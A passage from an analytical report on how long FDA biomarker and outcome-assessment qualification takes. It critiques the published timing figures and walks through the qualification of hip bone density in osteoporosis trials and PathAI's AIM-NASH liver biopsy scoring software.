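The averages leave out many projects. Collins and colleagues had LOI dates for 43 of the 61 accepted biomarkers. They could time QP development for 16 projects but QP review for only 13, so at least three submitted plans had no recorded decision. The FDA may still have been reviewing those plans, so the averages could exclude the longest reviews. The COA averages also exclude the 22 legacy projects without review dates. If projects with complete records moved faster or slower than the rest, the published figures are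 biased, but outsiders cannot check this.

The samples are also so small that one or two projects could change the result. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true averages that would fit the data reasonably well. For COAs, the intervals calculated from the spread that Yang and colleagues report are about 3.0 to 4.2 months for LOI reviews, 4 to 13 months for QP reviews, and 4 to 21 months for FQP reviews. Even these ranges make the averages look more reliable than they are, because the formula assumes independent reviews from a stable process and works poorly for five lopsided values. The QP and FQP averages are above their targets, but the samples are too small to show that the FDA would miss those targets on average over many more reviews.

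The 47-month median for surrogate endpoints is based on four projects, so it is the midpoint of the middle two values. If the four were a random sample, even the full range from the shortest to the longest would have a one-in-eight chance of missing the true median.

It is also unclear which four projects these are. IFP found that only two of the five surrogate projects in the program had submitted an LOI before 2025: bone mineral density in 2018 and a combined measure for immunosuppressive drugs in 2019. A project that entered in 2025 could not have spent almost four years developing a plan by that July, so either IFP missed some earlier LOIs or the two sources count different projects. It is reasonable to believe that surrogates take longer than other biomarkers, but the 16-month difference is too uncertain to rely on.

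### The projects that have not finished

The largest problem is that the total duration of an unfinished project is unknown. If a project has been open for eight years, researchers know only that it will take at least eight. Statisticians call this right-censoring. Leaving out unfinished projects makes the process look faster than it is.

An average based only on completed projects can understate how long qualification takes. In a hypothetical group of ten projects that start on the same day, one finishes after 5 years, another finishes after 7, and eight are still open when someone collects the data after 8 years. The two completed projects took an average of 6 years, but reporting that "qualification takes 6 years on average" would badly mislead a new requestor, because the other eight had already taken 8 years without finishing.

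The standard remedy is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which uses the unfinished projects for as long as researchers have observed them. Each time a project finishes, the method takes the share of projects still open just before that moment and multiplies it by

1 − (projects finishing at that time ÷ projects still open and under observation just before it).

At year 5, one of ten open projects finishes, so the share unfinished falls to 9/10, or 90%. At year 7, one of the remaining nine finishes, and the share falls to 9/10 × 8/9, or 80%. It stays at 80% through year 8. The median is the time at which the share reaches 50%. The data end before that point, so the median is known only to exceed 8 years.

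In this simple case, counting the open projects gives the same answer. The method becomes useful when projects start at different times. Suppose five of the eight open projects started later and have only 6 years of follow-up. At year 7, only four projects remain under observation, including the one about to finish. The unfinished share then falls from 90% to 90% × 3/4, or 67.5%. The newer projects count in the calculation for their first 6 years and drop out after that. The average time for the two finished projects would still be 6 years.

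The COA average of about 6 years counts only qualified COAs, so it leaves out the 67 that the FDA still had in development at the start of 2026. Nobody has published total durations for the three most recently qualified COAs. This kind of average also tends to rise as a program ages, even if nothing slows down, because the quickest projects finish first. If a third project in the example finished at year 10, the average would rise from 6 years to 7.3.

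None of the seven qualified tools is a COA submitted after the Cures Act. This shows that no such COA was qualified quickly, but not that the new process is slower than the old one. When Yang and colleagues stopped collecting data in October 2024, even a COA submitted the day after the Act had been in the program for less than eight years, so it could not yet have taken as long as the asthma diaries did.

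Right-censoring also affects the individual stages, and the 32 months for QP development is probably the worst case. Collins and colleagues could calculate this time only for projects whose requestors had submitted a plan. Of the accepted projects, 18 had reached the QP stage and 30 were still at the LOI stage. Only 12 accepted projects had entered since November 2020, so at least 18 of the 30 were older projects that still had no plan by July 2025, compared with at most 18 older projects that had one.

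So half or more of the older projects had not reached a QP, although most had probably been free to submit one for about four years or longer. The group's median time to a QP is therefore likely to be at least four years. This estimate assumes that the count of 12 is complete and that few of the 30 had a QP waiting at the FDA that was missing from the database. A Kaplan-Meier estimate would need the acceptance date of every project, including the stalled ones.

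Withdrawals would complicate that estimate, because the method assumes that projects whose records end before they finish are as likely to finish as those still being followed. That is reasonable for new projects but wrong for those their requestors have abandoned, which will never finish, and it may be wrong for dormant projects that nobody has formally withdrawn. Researchers would do better to estimate the chance that a project ever finishes separately from the time it takes if it does.

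### Errors in the published figures, and who produced them

Collins and colleagues write that the median QP review of 14 months exceeded the target by seven months, but the target is six months, so the overrun is eight. Friends of Cancer Research's summary gives the target as six months in one paragraph and seven in another, which may be the source of the mistake. The organization's 2026 white paper repeats the seven-month overrun. The summary also gives the median QP development time as 31 months instead of 32, perhaps because it used the figure for projects other than surrogates. None of these errors changes the overall conclusions.

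Both research teams had reason to present qualification as slow. Collins and colleagues work for an advocacy organization that wants dedicated funding for the biomarker program and published its summary while the FDA and drug companies were negotiating the next round of user fees. Most of the COA study's authors work for Genentech, which pays those fees and would benefit from faster qualification.

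The two teams took their dates from the FDA's public records, but they chose what to measure and how to describe it. Starting the biomarker clock at submission, then comparing the result with a target that starts later, makes the FDA look worse. So does emphasizing the average COA review time over the share of reviews that met the target. Other choices and mistakes favored the agency. Yang and colleagues used the FDA's own clock, Collins and colleagues understated the QP overrun by a month, and both teams left unfinished projects out of their averages. There is no sign that either team picked its methods to reach a particular answer.

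The white paper takes its durations from Collins and colleagues, so it should not count as a third, independent source. Its working group also included one biomarker-study author and two COA-study authors, along with staff from C-Path and PathAI, which have both taken tools through the program.

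## What happened to the tools that were qualified under the new process?

Hip bone mineral density, which can now replace fracture counts in osteoporosis trials, took nine years and eight months from first submission to qualification. PathAI's AIM-NASH, software that helps pathologists score liver biopsies, took five years and seven months. The bone researchers spent years collecting old trial data from drug companies. PathAI already had its biopsies, but it spent more than two years exchanging drafts of its qualification plan with the FDA.

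### Why researchers wanted to stop counting fractures

Osteoporosis weakens bones until they break easily. Even among people at high risk, few have a fracture in any given year, so a trial that counts fractures has to be very large. IFP estimates that a typical final-stage trial enrolls 10,000 to 16,000 participants, takes three to five years and costs at least $500 million. Merck enrolled more than 16,000 women to test odanacatib, then abandoned the drug because it raised the risk of stroke.

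Good existing drugs make the problem worse because doctors are reluctant to give a placebo to someone likely to break a hip. Researchers therefore recruit people at lower risk, and the trial needs even more participants.

Nearly all of these trials also measured bone mineral density with a DXA scan, a low-dose X-ray at two energies. Doctors have used the scan since the 1980s. If a rise in density reliably predicted fewer fractures, a company could test a drug on hundreds of people instead of thousands.

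The FDA had good reason to be careful about this. Drug developers had used bone density as a surrogate until a major trial showed that fluoride raised density without preventing fractures. Fluoride makes bone mineral denser but more brittle. From the mid-1990s, companies had to show that their drugs reduced fractures.

IFP argues that fluoride was chemically unusual, because nearly all other osteoporosis drugs work by slowing the breakdown of bone or speeding its growth. It adds that animal tests would now catch such a drug before it reached patients. This is a fair defense of bone density for familiar kinds of drug, but the FDA was also deciding about drugs that nobody had invented yet. Trials of familiar drugs cannot show how often density would fail to predict fractures with an unfamiliar one. Kawaguchi (2026) similarly argues in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total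 hip BMD* that a drug with a new mechanism may need additional evidence.

### Five years of collecting data

The project, later named SABRE (Study to Advance BMD as a Regulatory Endpoint), began in 2013 at the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH), a charity that builds research partnerships between government and industry. The academics who led it fitted the work around their other duties.

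SABRE's researchers asked companies for individual patient records from finished trials rather than running new ones. IFP's interviews with three of the project's leaders suggest that getting these records was the slowest part. Some datasets had changed hands through mergers and licensing deals, so the team first had to find out who owned them. Lawyers then had to agree on terms. According to *Diabetes Mellitus and the Benefit of Antiresorptive Therapy on Fracture Risk*, which uses the SABRE data, some sponsors were unable or unwilling to share their trial data.

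The team stopped adding data in 2018, after it received the odanacatib records. FNIH's *Legacy Biomarker Qualification Project Status Update 1* (2016) lists 155,189 patients. In ASBMR's *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025), Dennis Black, one of SABRE's leaders, puts the final count at 52 trials and 160,000 patients, from about 15 companies.

The evidence was smaller than those totals suggest. Only 103,116 of the 155,189 patients had a bone density measurement. Two hormone therapy trials, for example, contributed more than 27,000 women, but fewer than 2,000 of them had been scanned. The main test of the surrogate also treats each trial as a single data point, so the 2018 version based on patient records had 21 data points.

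### How the team tested the surrogate

For each trial, the researchers calculated two numbers. One was the percentage change in bone density in the treated group minus the change in the placebo group. The other was the relative risk of fracture, meaning the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the placebo group. They then fitted a line through the trials:

log(relative risk) = a + b × (difference in bone density change)

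Trials with more fractures carried more weight because their risk estimates were more precise. In an early version based on published results, a drug that raised hip density by 2 percentage points more than placebo was predicted to reduce spine fractures by 28%, and a drug that raised it by 6 points more was predicted to reduce them by 66%. Each extra point of density lowered the predicted risk by about 17%.

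R² measures how closely the trials follow the line:

R² = 1 − (variation the line leaves unexplained ÷ total variation between trials)

R² ranges from 0, where the change in density predicts none of the variation in trials' effects on fractures, to 1, where it predicts each trial's effect perfectly. Researchers often consider a surrogate strong if its R² is at least 0.65, though regulators do not use that as a threshold for acceptance. IFP points out that diastolic blood pressure, a long-accepted surrogate for stroke, has an R² of only 0.58.

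The published results fell short of that benchmark. Across 38 trials, R² for spine fractures was between 0.54 and 0.63, depending on where in the body researchers measured bone density. For hip fractures, the highest value was 0.48. The researchers found no strong association for other fractures outside the spine.

The patient records gave a better result. Published trials had measured density after different lengths of time and defined fractures in different ways. With the original records, SABRE could use density at 24 months in every trial and apply one set of fracture definitions. At least one density measure then passed 0.65 for spine fractures, and at least one did for non-spine fractures. This is the best argument that the years of data collection were worth it. But the test was lenient, because SABRE measured density at three sites and only one had to pass.

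Hip fractures still had a lower R². They are the rarest of the three types, with about 1,600 in the database, so chance affects each trial's result more. The team also calculated a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest gain in density that would predict a statistically significant reduction in fractures. For hip fractures, it was 3.18%.

A second test used individual patients. The researchers estimated a drug's effect on fractures, added each patient's change in density to the model, and checked how much of the drug's effect disappeared:

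proportion explained = 1 − (drug effect after adding density ÷ drug effect before)

Hip density at 24 months explained 62% of the effect on spine fractures, 65% of the effect on hip fractures and 67% of the effect on non-spine fractures. The estimate for hip fractures was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 98%. The FDA told the team it would treat this measure as exploratory.

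### From letter to decision

The FDA's public file explains why IFP gives both seven and nine years for the approval. The 2018 document that IFP counts as the letter of intent is a status update for a legacy project, with the original letter attached. The update form is dated April 26, 2016, but describes the database as of August 2018, so the date is almost certainly that of the original letter. NIH's *Regulatory qualification for DXA bone mineral density as a surrogate endpoint* (2022), a grant summary, also says work with the FDA began in 2016.

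Both figures are correct, but they are measured from different starting points. Counting from first submission, as for the COAs, bone density took longer to qualify than any of the six COAs whose total time is known.

The 2016 date also makes bone density a legacy project, because the letter arrived almost eight months before the Cures Act became law. Only the plan and package stages took place under the new rules. That leaves between one and five tools that have gone through the whole section 507 process.

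The FDA's reply to the letter asked for a detailed statistical plan, documentation of the database, and technical specifications for the scanners in the old trials. It suggested setting aside part of the data to check the results. It also asked which kind of surrogate SABRE was proposing, and SABRE chose the validated kind, which can support ordinary approval. SABRE could not supply the scanner details, because the trials had used hundreds of clinics and nobody had published that information. It left most of the statistical questions for the qualification plan, which it expected to develop with the FDA over the next one to two years.

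The FDA accepted the plan in 2022, about four years later. SABRE submitted its full package in August 2023, according to NIH RePORTER's *Planning for biomarker qualification, implementation and dissemination for BMD as a surrogate*. The FDA took seven months to declare the package reviewable, then agreed in March 2024 to finish by January 2025. It missed that date by 11 months and qualified the measure on December 19, 2025.

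Of the twelve years, data collection took about five, from 2013 to 2018, and overlapped with the first exchanges with the FDA. Writing the plan and getting it accepted took about four, and preparing the package took about one. The FDA then had the package for 28 months. The published accounts do not separate SABRE's work from the FDA's review in the four years before the plan was accepted, so the FDA's total review time is unknown. It was at least 28 months, minus any time SABRE spent answering questions.

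In July 2025, while the package was still under review, the FDA allowed the company Entera Bio to use bone density as the main endpoint in its own final-stage trial. IFP complains that such private deals defeat the purpose of qualification. But companies ordinarily get biomarkers accepted this way, and refusing Entera would have delayed a drug because of the FDA's own backlog. Still, the decision suggests that FDA reviewers were already comfortable with the measure five months before the agency qualified it for everyone else.

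### What $2 million paid for

IFP reports that SABRE spent roughly $2 million over more than a decade. Most of the money came from drug companies, with small grants from groups such as the National Dairy Council. Black told IFP that more staff would have sped up the data collection.

IFP describes the government's contribution as very small, but the FDA alone awarded the project $225,766 in 2022 and $250,000 in 2024, which together equal almost a quarter of IFP's $2 million total. Either the government's share was larger than IFP suggests, or the total leaves out some of the grants. The FDA was also paying for part of the work on an application it was reviewing.

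The $2 million covers only the reuse of evidence from trials the companies had already paid for, the largest of which cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. A team that had to generate its own fracture data would have had to spend far more to do the same work.

### What the FDA qualified

The qualified measure is the percentage change in total hip bone density after 24 months, for final-stage trials in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. SABRE's first request, in a 2016 letter, was narrower. It proposed using density to predict only hip fractures, and only for drugs that had already reduced spine fractures in a trial. The FDA's announcement presents the measure as an alternative to fracture endpoints and does not mention the condition about spine fractures. SABRE had asked in the letter whether density might be enough without evidence on spine fractures.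 The FDA replied that this was reasonable to consider, but it would expect changes in hip density to track fractures at other sites too.

The qualification applies to groups, not individuals. A drug that raises average hip density more than its comparator probably prevents fractures, but one woman's scan does not show whether she will break a bone. Kawaguchi also notes that the measure does not replace safety data. Smaller trials are less likely to detect rare side effects, and FNIH listed this among the main risks of its proposal. A trial of 500 people would probably have missed the stroke risk that ended odanacatib's development.

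IFP estimates that the new trials could enroll 500 to 1,000 patients and last less than 18 months. The enrollment estimate is plausible, and Kawaguchi cites simulations in which trials of about 500 people generally reached the same conclusion from bone density as from fractures. But 18 months is too short, because the qualified measure requires a scan at 24 months.

### AIM-NASH and its three drafts

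Metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH, formerly called NASH) is a liver disease in which fat builds up and causes inflammation and scarring. To decide who can join a trial and whether a drug worked, pathologists score liver biopsies for fat, inflammation, cell damage, and the stage of scarring (fibrosis), which runs from 0 to 4, but they often disagree on the scores. AIM-NASH analyzes an image of the biopsy and proposes the scores.

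PathAI listed its dealings with the FDA in *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response*, a January 2024 document for European regulators. It met the FDA in January 2020 and submitted its letter of intent on April 30. The FDA issued its decision on September 18, less than five months later. PathAI sent a draft qualification plan on December 21, three months after the decision. The median for that step is 32 months for biomarkers in general.

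Then the process slowed down. The FDA sent reviewability memoranda in January 2021, June 2021 and March 2022, and PathAI revised the plan after each one. Eleven months after the third revision, the FDA asked for more information. PathAI replied two weeks later, on March 14, 2023.

By then, 27 months had passed since the first draft. The FDA had held the plan for about 20 of those months and PathAI for about six. PathAI took more than two weeks to respond only once, in 2021, when it waited for a feedback meeting before revising the plan. These figures do not show who was at fault, because the early drafts may have had serious gaps and PathAI's list does not give the FDA's reasons for sending them back.

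The FDA's way of measuring review time would exclude the first 15 months if the clock started with the third memorandum. Even then, the agency would have missed its six-month target, because it did not request information until 11 months after that memorandum.

PathAI's list ends in March 2023 and shows no decision on the plan. If the list was complete when PathAI sent it in January 2024, the plan had been pending for more than three years by then. The FDA would then have accepted the plan, received the full package and finished its review in the 22 months before it qualified the tool on December 8, 2025. That would be fast but plausible, because PathAI had already finished its main validation study.

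### How accurate is AIM-NASH?

PathAI had about 16,400 slides from nine clinical trials, in two stains, available for training. It first tested the software on 632 biopsies from another trial, then on 231 from two more. Three expert pathologists scored each set, and PathAI compared the software's scores with their consensus.

It measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses:

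kappa = 1 − (average disagreement observed ÷ average disagreement expected by chance)

In the second test, the software's agreement with the consensus on fibrosis had a kappa of 0.70, compared with 0.65 between pairs of pathologists, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The software also scored higher on the other three features. However, the comparison gives the software an advantage, because a consensus averages out individual mistakes and is therefore easier to agree with than a single pathologist.

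The main validation study made a fairer comparison by measuring pathologists using AIM-NASH and pathologists working alone against the same expert reference. For fibrosis, the assisted readings matched the reference exactly in 932 of 1,429 biopsies, or 65%. The figure for pathologists working alone works out at about 63%.

PathAI advertises that the tool is as accurate as a consensus of pathologists. The FDA (2025) makes a more modest claim, that assisted readings agreed with the expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. The fibrosis results support the FDA's claim. The tool's clearer advantage is that the algorithm gives the same score every time it analyzes the same image. This removes one source of error in trials that compare biopsies taken a year or more apart, although the algorithm could still repeat the same mistake each time.

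AIM-NASH performed particularly poorly on stage 1 fibrosis. The experts put 170 biopsies at that stage, and the assisted readings agreed on only 35% of them, compared with 60% for pathologists working alone. The assisted readings put 77 of the 170 at stage 2 or 3 instead. Many MASH trials accept only patients at those two stages, so they could enroll some people with milder disease. The assisted readings were better than unassisted ones at recognizing stage 3 (79% compared with 67%).

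The experts placed 943 biopsies at the eligible fibrosis stages, 2 and 3, and 944 were at those stages in the assisted readings. Only 804 biopsies were in both groups, so the experts would have excluded about 15% of the patients who were eligible on fibrosis stage under the AIM-NASH readings.

### Who makes the final decision?

The FDA requires a pathologist to review the whole biopsy image and the software's output, then accept or reject the scores. The pathologist is fully responsible for the result. PathAI described the scores as a surrogate endpoint in the title of its *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)*, but the FDA's announcement describes a tool that helps pathologists assess the disease.

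The pathologist may have less control than this suggests. In the workflow that PathAI described to the European regulators, a pathologist could change the software's score only if they disagreed with it by more than one point. If the software assigned stage 2 and the pathologist thought it was stage 3, the score would stay at 2. Such disagreements matter because a one-stage change in fibrosis can decide whether a trial counts a patient as having improved. The FDA may have approved a different rule, but its announcement doesn't include this detail.

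The announcement also does not cover what happens when PathAI updates the software. Updates are a problem for any qualified algorithm because the validation results apply only to the version tested. A new version could score the same biopsy differently, so if a company switched versions in the middle of a trial, a patient could appear to improve because the software had changed. The European terms address a similar problem with equipment by limiting the tool to images from one model of scanner.

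### The 2026 questionnaire

The only identifiable tool from 2026 is C-Path's fatigue questionnaire for people with rheumatoid arthritis. Its final review took between 27 and 32 months, about three times the target and longer than the equivalent review for bone density.

### Why one took longer than the other

| Step | Hip bone density | AIM-NASH |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | April 26, 2016 | April 30, 2020 |
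| First draft of the plan | Between August 2018 and 2022 | December 21, 2020 |
| FDA acceptance of the plan | 2022 | After March 2023 |
| Full package | August 2023 | After March 2023 |
| Package declared reviewable | March 2024 | Not published |
| Qualification | December 19, 2025 | December 8, 2025 |

The biggest difference between SABRE and PathAI was access to data. SABRE depended on companies that had little reason to hurry, while PathAI had the biopsies, a full-time staff and a product to sell. SABRE was also asking the FDA to accept more risk, because if bone density turned out to be misleading, the agency could approve drugs that do not prevent fractures. With AIM-NASH, a pathologist checks the score, and someone else can still read the biopsy.

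PathAI's experience also suggests that requestors can shorten the process only so much by working faster. PathAI wrote its first plan in a tenth of the usual time and answered most questions within two weeks, but the process still took more than five and a half years. The FDA's targets for its three reviews total 19 months.

Neither project shows how long qualification takes when a requestor has to run new clinical trials, because both relied on patients whom other researchers had already enrolled. SABRE spent much of its time tracking down other people's data, which a team that runs its own study would not have to do. Its timeline is therefore a poor guide to how long a new study would take, though that could still be many years. It also doesn't support IFP's argument that, because bone density took over a decade, newly discovered biomarkers could take several decades.

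These cases also cannot show what makes a project succeed. SABRE had a familiar biomarker and a very large database, and PathAI had money and a commercial motive, but some of the projects that stalled may have had the same advantages. Finding out would require equally detailed histories of the failures, which have attracted much less attention.

It is also too early to know whether qualification will bring patients new drugs sooner. Any osteoporosis trial that began after the FDA's decision and uses the qualified measure must follow patients for 24 months, so the first results cannot arrive before December 2027.

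## How much of the delay comes from applicants?

Requestors account for a large part of the delay, probably more than half of the time it takes to get a biomarker plan accepted. They took a median of 32 months to submit a plan, while the FDA's first two reviews took about 20 months together. Gathering the evidence clearly takes requestors years. Weak submissions, which the FDA sends back, are common but seem to add months rather than years. Requestors probably also move slowly because finishing brings them little reward, but the FDA's database doesn't show whether the requestor of a stalled project is busy with a study or has lost interest.

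### What the FDA finds missing

The FDA's *Common Context of Use Deficiencies to Avoid* (2026) lists ten common faults in biomarker submissions. Four are kinds of vagueness: proposing several contexts of use at once, claiming that the biomarker works across many diseases, describing the disease too loosely, and not specifying the patients.

Three more faults concern the proposed purpose. Some requestors propose a biomarker that would help doctors treat patients, or help a company make internal decisions, but would not help the FDA judge a drug. Others propose an exploratory endpoint, which researchers measure to learn something but don't use to support a claim, and never connect it to a regulatory decision. The last three faults are a missing scientific rationale, no stated advantage over existing biomarkers, and the wrong format.

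The FDA's example for GLDH, a liver enzyme it qualified in 2025, shows how specific a context of use has to be. In its revised outline for letters of intent, published in February 2026, the agency describes GLDH as a safety biomarker for trial participants whose standard liver tests are high because of muscle injury, when researchers suspect that the drug has also harmed the liver. Researchers must use it alongside the standard tests, and the FDA notes that nobody has studied it in people who already have liver disease. A requestor who wrote "GLDH detects liver injury in trials and in the clinic" would have named no population and mixed drug development with patient care.

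This can look like fussiness, but the population changes what a test result means. Suppose a biomarker correctly flags 80% of patients who will get worse and correctly clears 80% of those who won't. The share of flagged patients who really do get worse is the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

If 500 of 1,000 patients will get worse, the biomarker flags 400 of those 500 and 100 of the others, so its predictive value is 80%. If only 100 will get worse, it flags 80 of those 100 and 180 of the others, and its predictive value drops to 31%. The test is equally accurate in both groups, but most of the patients a company chose with it as high-risk in the second group would not get worse. Evidence from one population therefore cannot support a context of use that covers everybody.

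The FDA does not say how often each fault occurs or how many submissions it sends back. It reviews a submission only if the submission has a single context of use and names a population. Time spent fixing a submission to meet those conditions therefore falls in the reviewability assessment, before the review clock starts.

For COAs, the three assessments together averaged about three and a half months, while the whole process averaged six years for those that qualified. Even if requestors caused all of the assessment time, weak paperwork would explain very little of the total. The averages leave out submissions that never passed, and individual cases can take much longer. PathAI and the FDA spent 15 months on three drafts of the AIM-NASH plan before the third memorandum.

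For biomarkers, Collins and colleagues count the time requestors spend rewriting their submissions as FDA review time, so their six-month median for reviewing letters of intent may include some of that time.

The FDA could also have helped sooner. Version 1.0 of its list of common mistakes is dated January 2026, about 19 years after the program began. Before then, requestors could consult the FDA's outline and ask for meetings, but a plain list of mistakes would have taken little effort to write in 2017.

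### Similar tools, different decisions

The FDA's table of unfinished COAs lists the agency's decisions but not its reasons. Some of the refused measures closely resemble accepted ones, however, and comparing them may help explain the decisions.

By July 2021, when the FDA last updated that table, it had refused the letters of intent for nine of the listed COAs and the qualification plans for two. Another 54 had an accepted letter but no accepted plan, and three had an accepted plan. The FDA had refused the letters of about one in eight of these 68 projects. The actual refusal rate was probably higher, because a project that was first refused and later accepted appears only as accepted.

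Four of the nine refused letters proposed very broad uses. One covered patients having any kind of surgery and anesthesia, another covered adults with any type or stage of cancer, and two covered children with itch without naming a disease. This fits the FDA's complaint about biomarkers.

But breadth cannot be the whole explanation. The refused cancer measure was the physical functioning scale of the EORTC QLQ-C30, a quality-of-life questionnaire from a European cancer research organization. The FDA had accepted both the letter and the plan for another measure of physical function, from PROMIS, a family of standard questionnaires. The PROMIS measure also covered adults with solid tumors or blood cancers, though only those on active treatment who were not completely disabled. The FDA considers whether other efforts are already under way when it decides which COAs to accept, so it may have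 seen less need for a second tool for the same purpose.

The FDA also accepted the letter of intent for a PROMIS questionnaire on fatigue in children aged 8 to 17 with Crohn's disease, but refused the letter for a closely matched PROMIS questionnaire on how much pain interferes with daily life. Both questionnaires were for the same patients, so a badly defined population is an unlikely reason for the refusal.

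Both refused plans were for exercise tests in COPD. One requestor specified patients with moderate to very severe lung impairment and a smoking history of more than ten pack-years (a pack a day for ten years, or the equivalent). The other wrote only "COPD patients". Since the FDA refused even the more specific plan, its main objection was more likely to the tests themselves or the evidence for them than to a vague population, though two plans are too few to be confident.

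The hardest refusal to interpret is the unexplained one at the final stage. Yang and colleagues found it surprising because the requestor could get the FDA's advice along the way. It would be less surprising if the final studies had gone badly. When the FDA accepts a plan, it agrees to how the tool will be tested, but it still has to judge the results. But if the FDA raised an objection at the end that it could have raised years earlier, it was partly responsible for the failure.

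### What a qualification plan demands

After proposing an idea in a letter of intent, a requestor has to commit, in a plan, to a test that the idea could fail. The FDA's *Biomarker Qualification Plan*, which outlines what the plan should contain, shows why this takes so much work.

The requestor must first settle the measurement method. The FDA expects it to have chosen the equipment and written procedure by the end of the plan stage. The requestor must also describe how it will check accuracy and repeatability across days, operators and sites, how long samples remain stable, and which drugs or substances in the blood could distort the result. It must explain how it will keep the measurement from drifting over the years. A laboratory that has used a test only for its own research may never have done any of this.

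The FDA then wants the clinical studies fixed in advance, including the algorithms, the cut-offs and a separate statistical analysis plan. If researchers choose a cut-off after seeing the results, they can pick the one that makes the biomarker look best. The requestor must also say what would go wrong if the biomarker misled a drug developer, and how to limit the damage. Ideally, the requestor tests the biomarker on data not used to develop it. If it can't, it has to explain why no such data exist and why the biomarker doesn't need them. The plan also has to address every recommendation in the FDA's reply to the letter of intent. For SABRE, the bone density project, those recommendations ranged from statistics to decades-old scanners.

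Gathering evidence can take a long time even when nothing has obviously gone wrong, as it has in osteoarthritis. *Biomarkers in osteoarthritis* (Hunter, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes a consortium that wants to predict whose knees will deteriorate, so that companies could enroll those people in trials and see sooner whether a drug works. In its first study, from 2012 to 2015, the consortium selected 600 knees from an existing long-term study, sorted them by whether pain, joint damage, both or neither had worsened after 48 months, and looked for earlier measurements that predicted the difference.

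The results were modest. The researchers used the C-statistic, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who got worse than to one who didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The best combinations of measurements taken at the start of the study scored between 0.64 and 0.67 for predicting worse pain and joint damage. Changes over the first 24 months did somewhat better, at 0.68 to 0.72.

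Those scores came from the same patients the researchers had used to search for good predictors, so the consortium needed to repeat the test on other patients and chose the placebo groups of several completed drug trials. In January 2023, Hunter and colleagues described this second phase as still under way, with qualification to follow if it succeeded. The FDA had accepted a letter of intent for a bone-texture biomarker in osteoarthritis almost three years earlier, and bone texture was among the measurements the consortium was still testing.

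The researchers spent that interval doing what they should do with a predictor that scores 0.67, but in the FDA's database it would look like the requestor was slow to follow up on an accepted letter of intent.

### Why surrogate endpoints need the most evidence

Surrogate endpoints are harder to establish than prognostic biomarkers because they have to predict how a drug will affect patients, not just what will happen to them. People with low bone density break more bones, for example, but the fluoride trial showed that a drug can raise density without preventing fractures. Requestors therefore need randomized trials that measured both the surrogate and the real outcome, preferably with several kinds of drug.

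Each trial adds only one data point to the main comparison, so requestors need many trials, and few organizations own that many. IFP examined the three surrogate projects with public documents and found that all three relied mainly on data from clinical trials, not on studies that only followed patients.

Sharing platforms such as Vivli and YODA give outside researchers access to some trial records. But the platforms are separate, many require a new application for each study, and some show too little in advance for researchers to tell whether a dataset is useful. A team starting today would probably still lose a lot of time getting trial data. The FDA seems to recognize the problem. In May 2026 it announced a biomarker "incubator" that will collect data from various sources to validate biomarkers, according to AgencyIQ's *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities*.

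Collins and colleagues attribute the 47-month median for surrogate plans to these heavier demands. That is plausible, but the surrogate projects in their data had generally advanced further than the others. Four of the five had submitted a plan, and the FDA had accepted three of those plans. None of the five was still at the letter of intent stage, compared with 30 of the 56 other accepted projects.

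The same pattern appears in the larger groups. Biomarkers that measure a response to a drug or exposure had a median development time of 38 months, longer than biomarkers in general. Yet only 10 of these 30 biomarkers were still at the letter stage, compared with 19 of the 30 that measure a disease or condition.

Among completed plans, those for surrogates took the longest to develop, but surrogate requestors were the most likely to complete one. If the stalled disease biomarker projects ever produce plans, those could have taken even longer than the surrogate plans. Strict evidence requirements do not seem to be why most projects remain at the first stage. The numbers are small, though, and teams willing to attempt a surrogate may be unusually determined or well connected.

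### Who applies

Most requestors are not drug companies. Partnerships and academics submitted 85% of the 86 COAs that Yang and colleagues found, and C-Path alone submitted 19. For biomarkers, Collins and colleagues refer readers to Shahzad and Stern's 2025 analysis, *Participants in the FDA's biomarker qualification program*.

Partnerships dominate partly because of how much data the FDA requires. After the agency issued its draft guidance in December 2018, BioCentury's *Biomarkers' road less traveled* (2019) predicted that most companies would still be unable to supply enough data and that the role of consortia would grow. A consortium can pool data from several companies' trials, but it has to get those companies to agree, and its members often have other jobs, as SABRE's leaders did.

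PathAI drafted its plan in three months, which might suggest that companies are faster than consortia. The COA figures seem to fit that pattern. C-Path's four qualified COAs took an average of seven years, while the academic who submitted the KCCQ took 4.3 years and the research company Evidera took five for the one COPD questionnaire with a known start date.

But researchers had published the KCCQ 15 years before its creator, John Spertus, submitted it, so much of the evidence already existed. PathAI also started with thousands of biopsy images. The amount of evidence available at the start explains these cases at least as well as the type of organization does.

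C-Path also succeeded more often than other applicants. By October 2024, the FDA had qualified four of its 19 COAs, compared with three of the other 67. Experience may help, but C-Path's four qualified COAs were also among the first nine projects by number, so they had more time to finish than most of the others.

### Who pays, and who benefits

In an FDA video quoted by Pagliarulo, Janet Woodcock, a former top FDA official, said that nobody is really in charge of developing biomarkers. A company that pays for qualification gets a tool that all its competitors can use for free. Economists call such a tool a public good and expect too few people to pay for it. IFP points out that universities reward the discovery of new biomarkers more than the slow work of validating old ones, so academics have little reason to fill the gap.

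The argument is easy to write down. Let C be the cost of qualifying a tool, p the chance of success, S the amount each company would save by using it, and n the number of companies that would use it. The project is worthwhile for the industry as a whole if

p × n × S > C

but a single company gains from paying the whole cost only if

p × S > C

A tool can easily be worth developing for the industry as a whole but not for any one company. If a tool had a 20% chance of success and would save ten companies $10 million each, the industry could expect to save $20 million, but each company only $2 million. If the work cost $5 million, no company would want to do it alone.

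The benefit to competitors explains why a company would refuse to fund the bone density work less well than IFP suggests. IFP estimates that using bone density as a surrogate could cut the cost of a final-stage trial from about $500 million to under $100 million, a saving of at least $400 million. SABRE cost about $2 million. A company planning one osteoporosis trial could expect to save more than it spent by paying for all of SABRE itself, even if the chance of success were only 1% and its competitors benefited too.

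Timing is a better explanation, as IFP also argues. Qualification can take longer than a company's whole program in a disease. To benefit from funding SABRE in 2013, a company would have had to expect to start an osteoporosis trial in 2026, and few companies can plan that far ahead.

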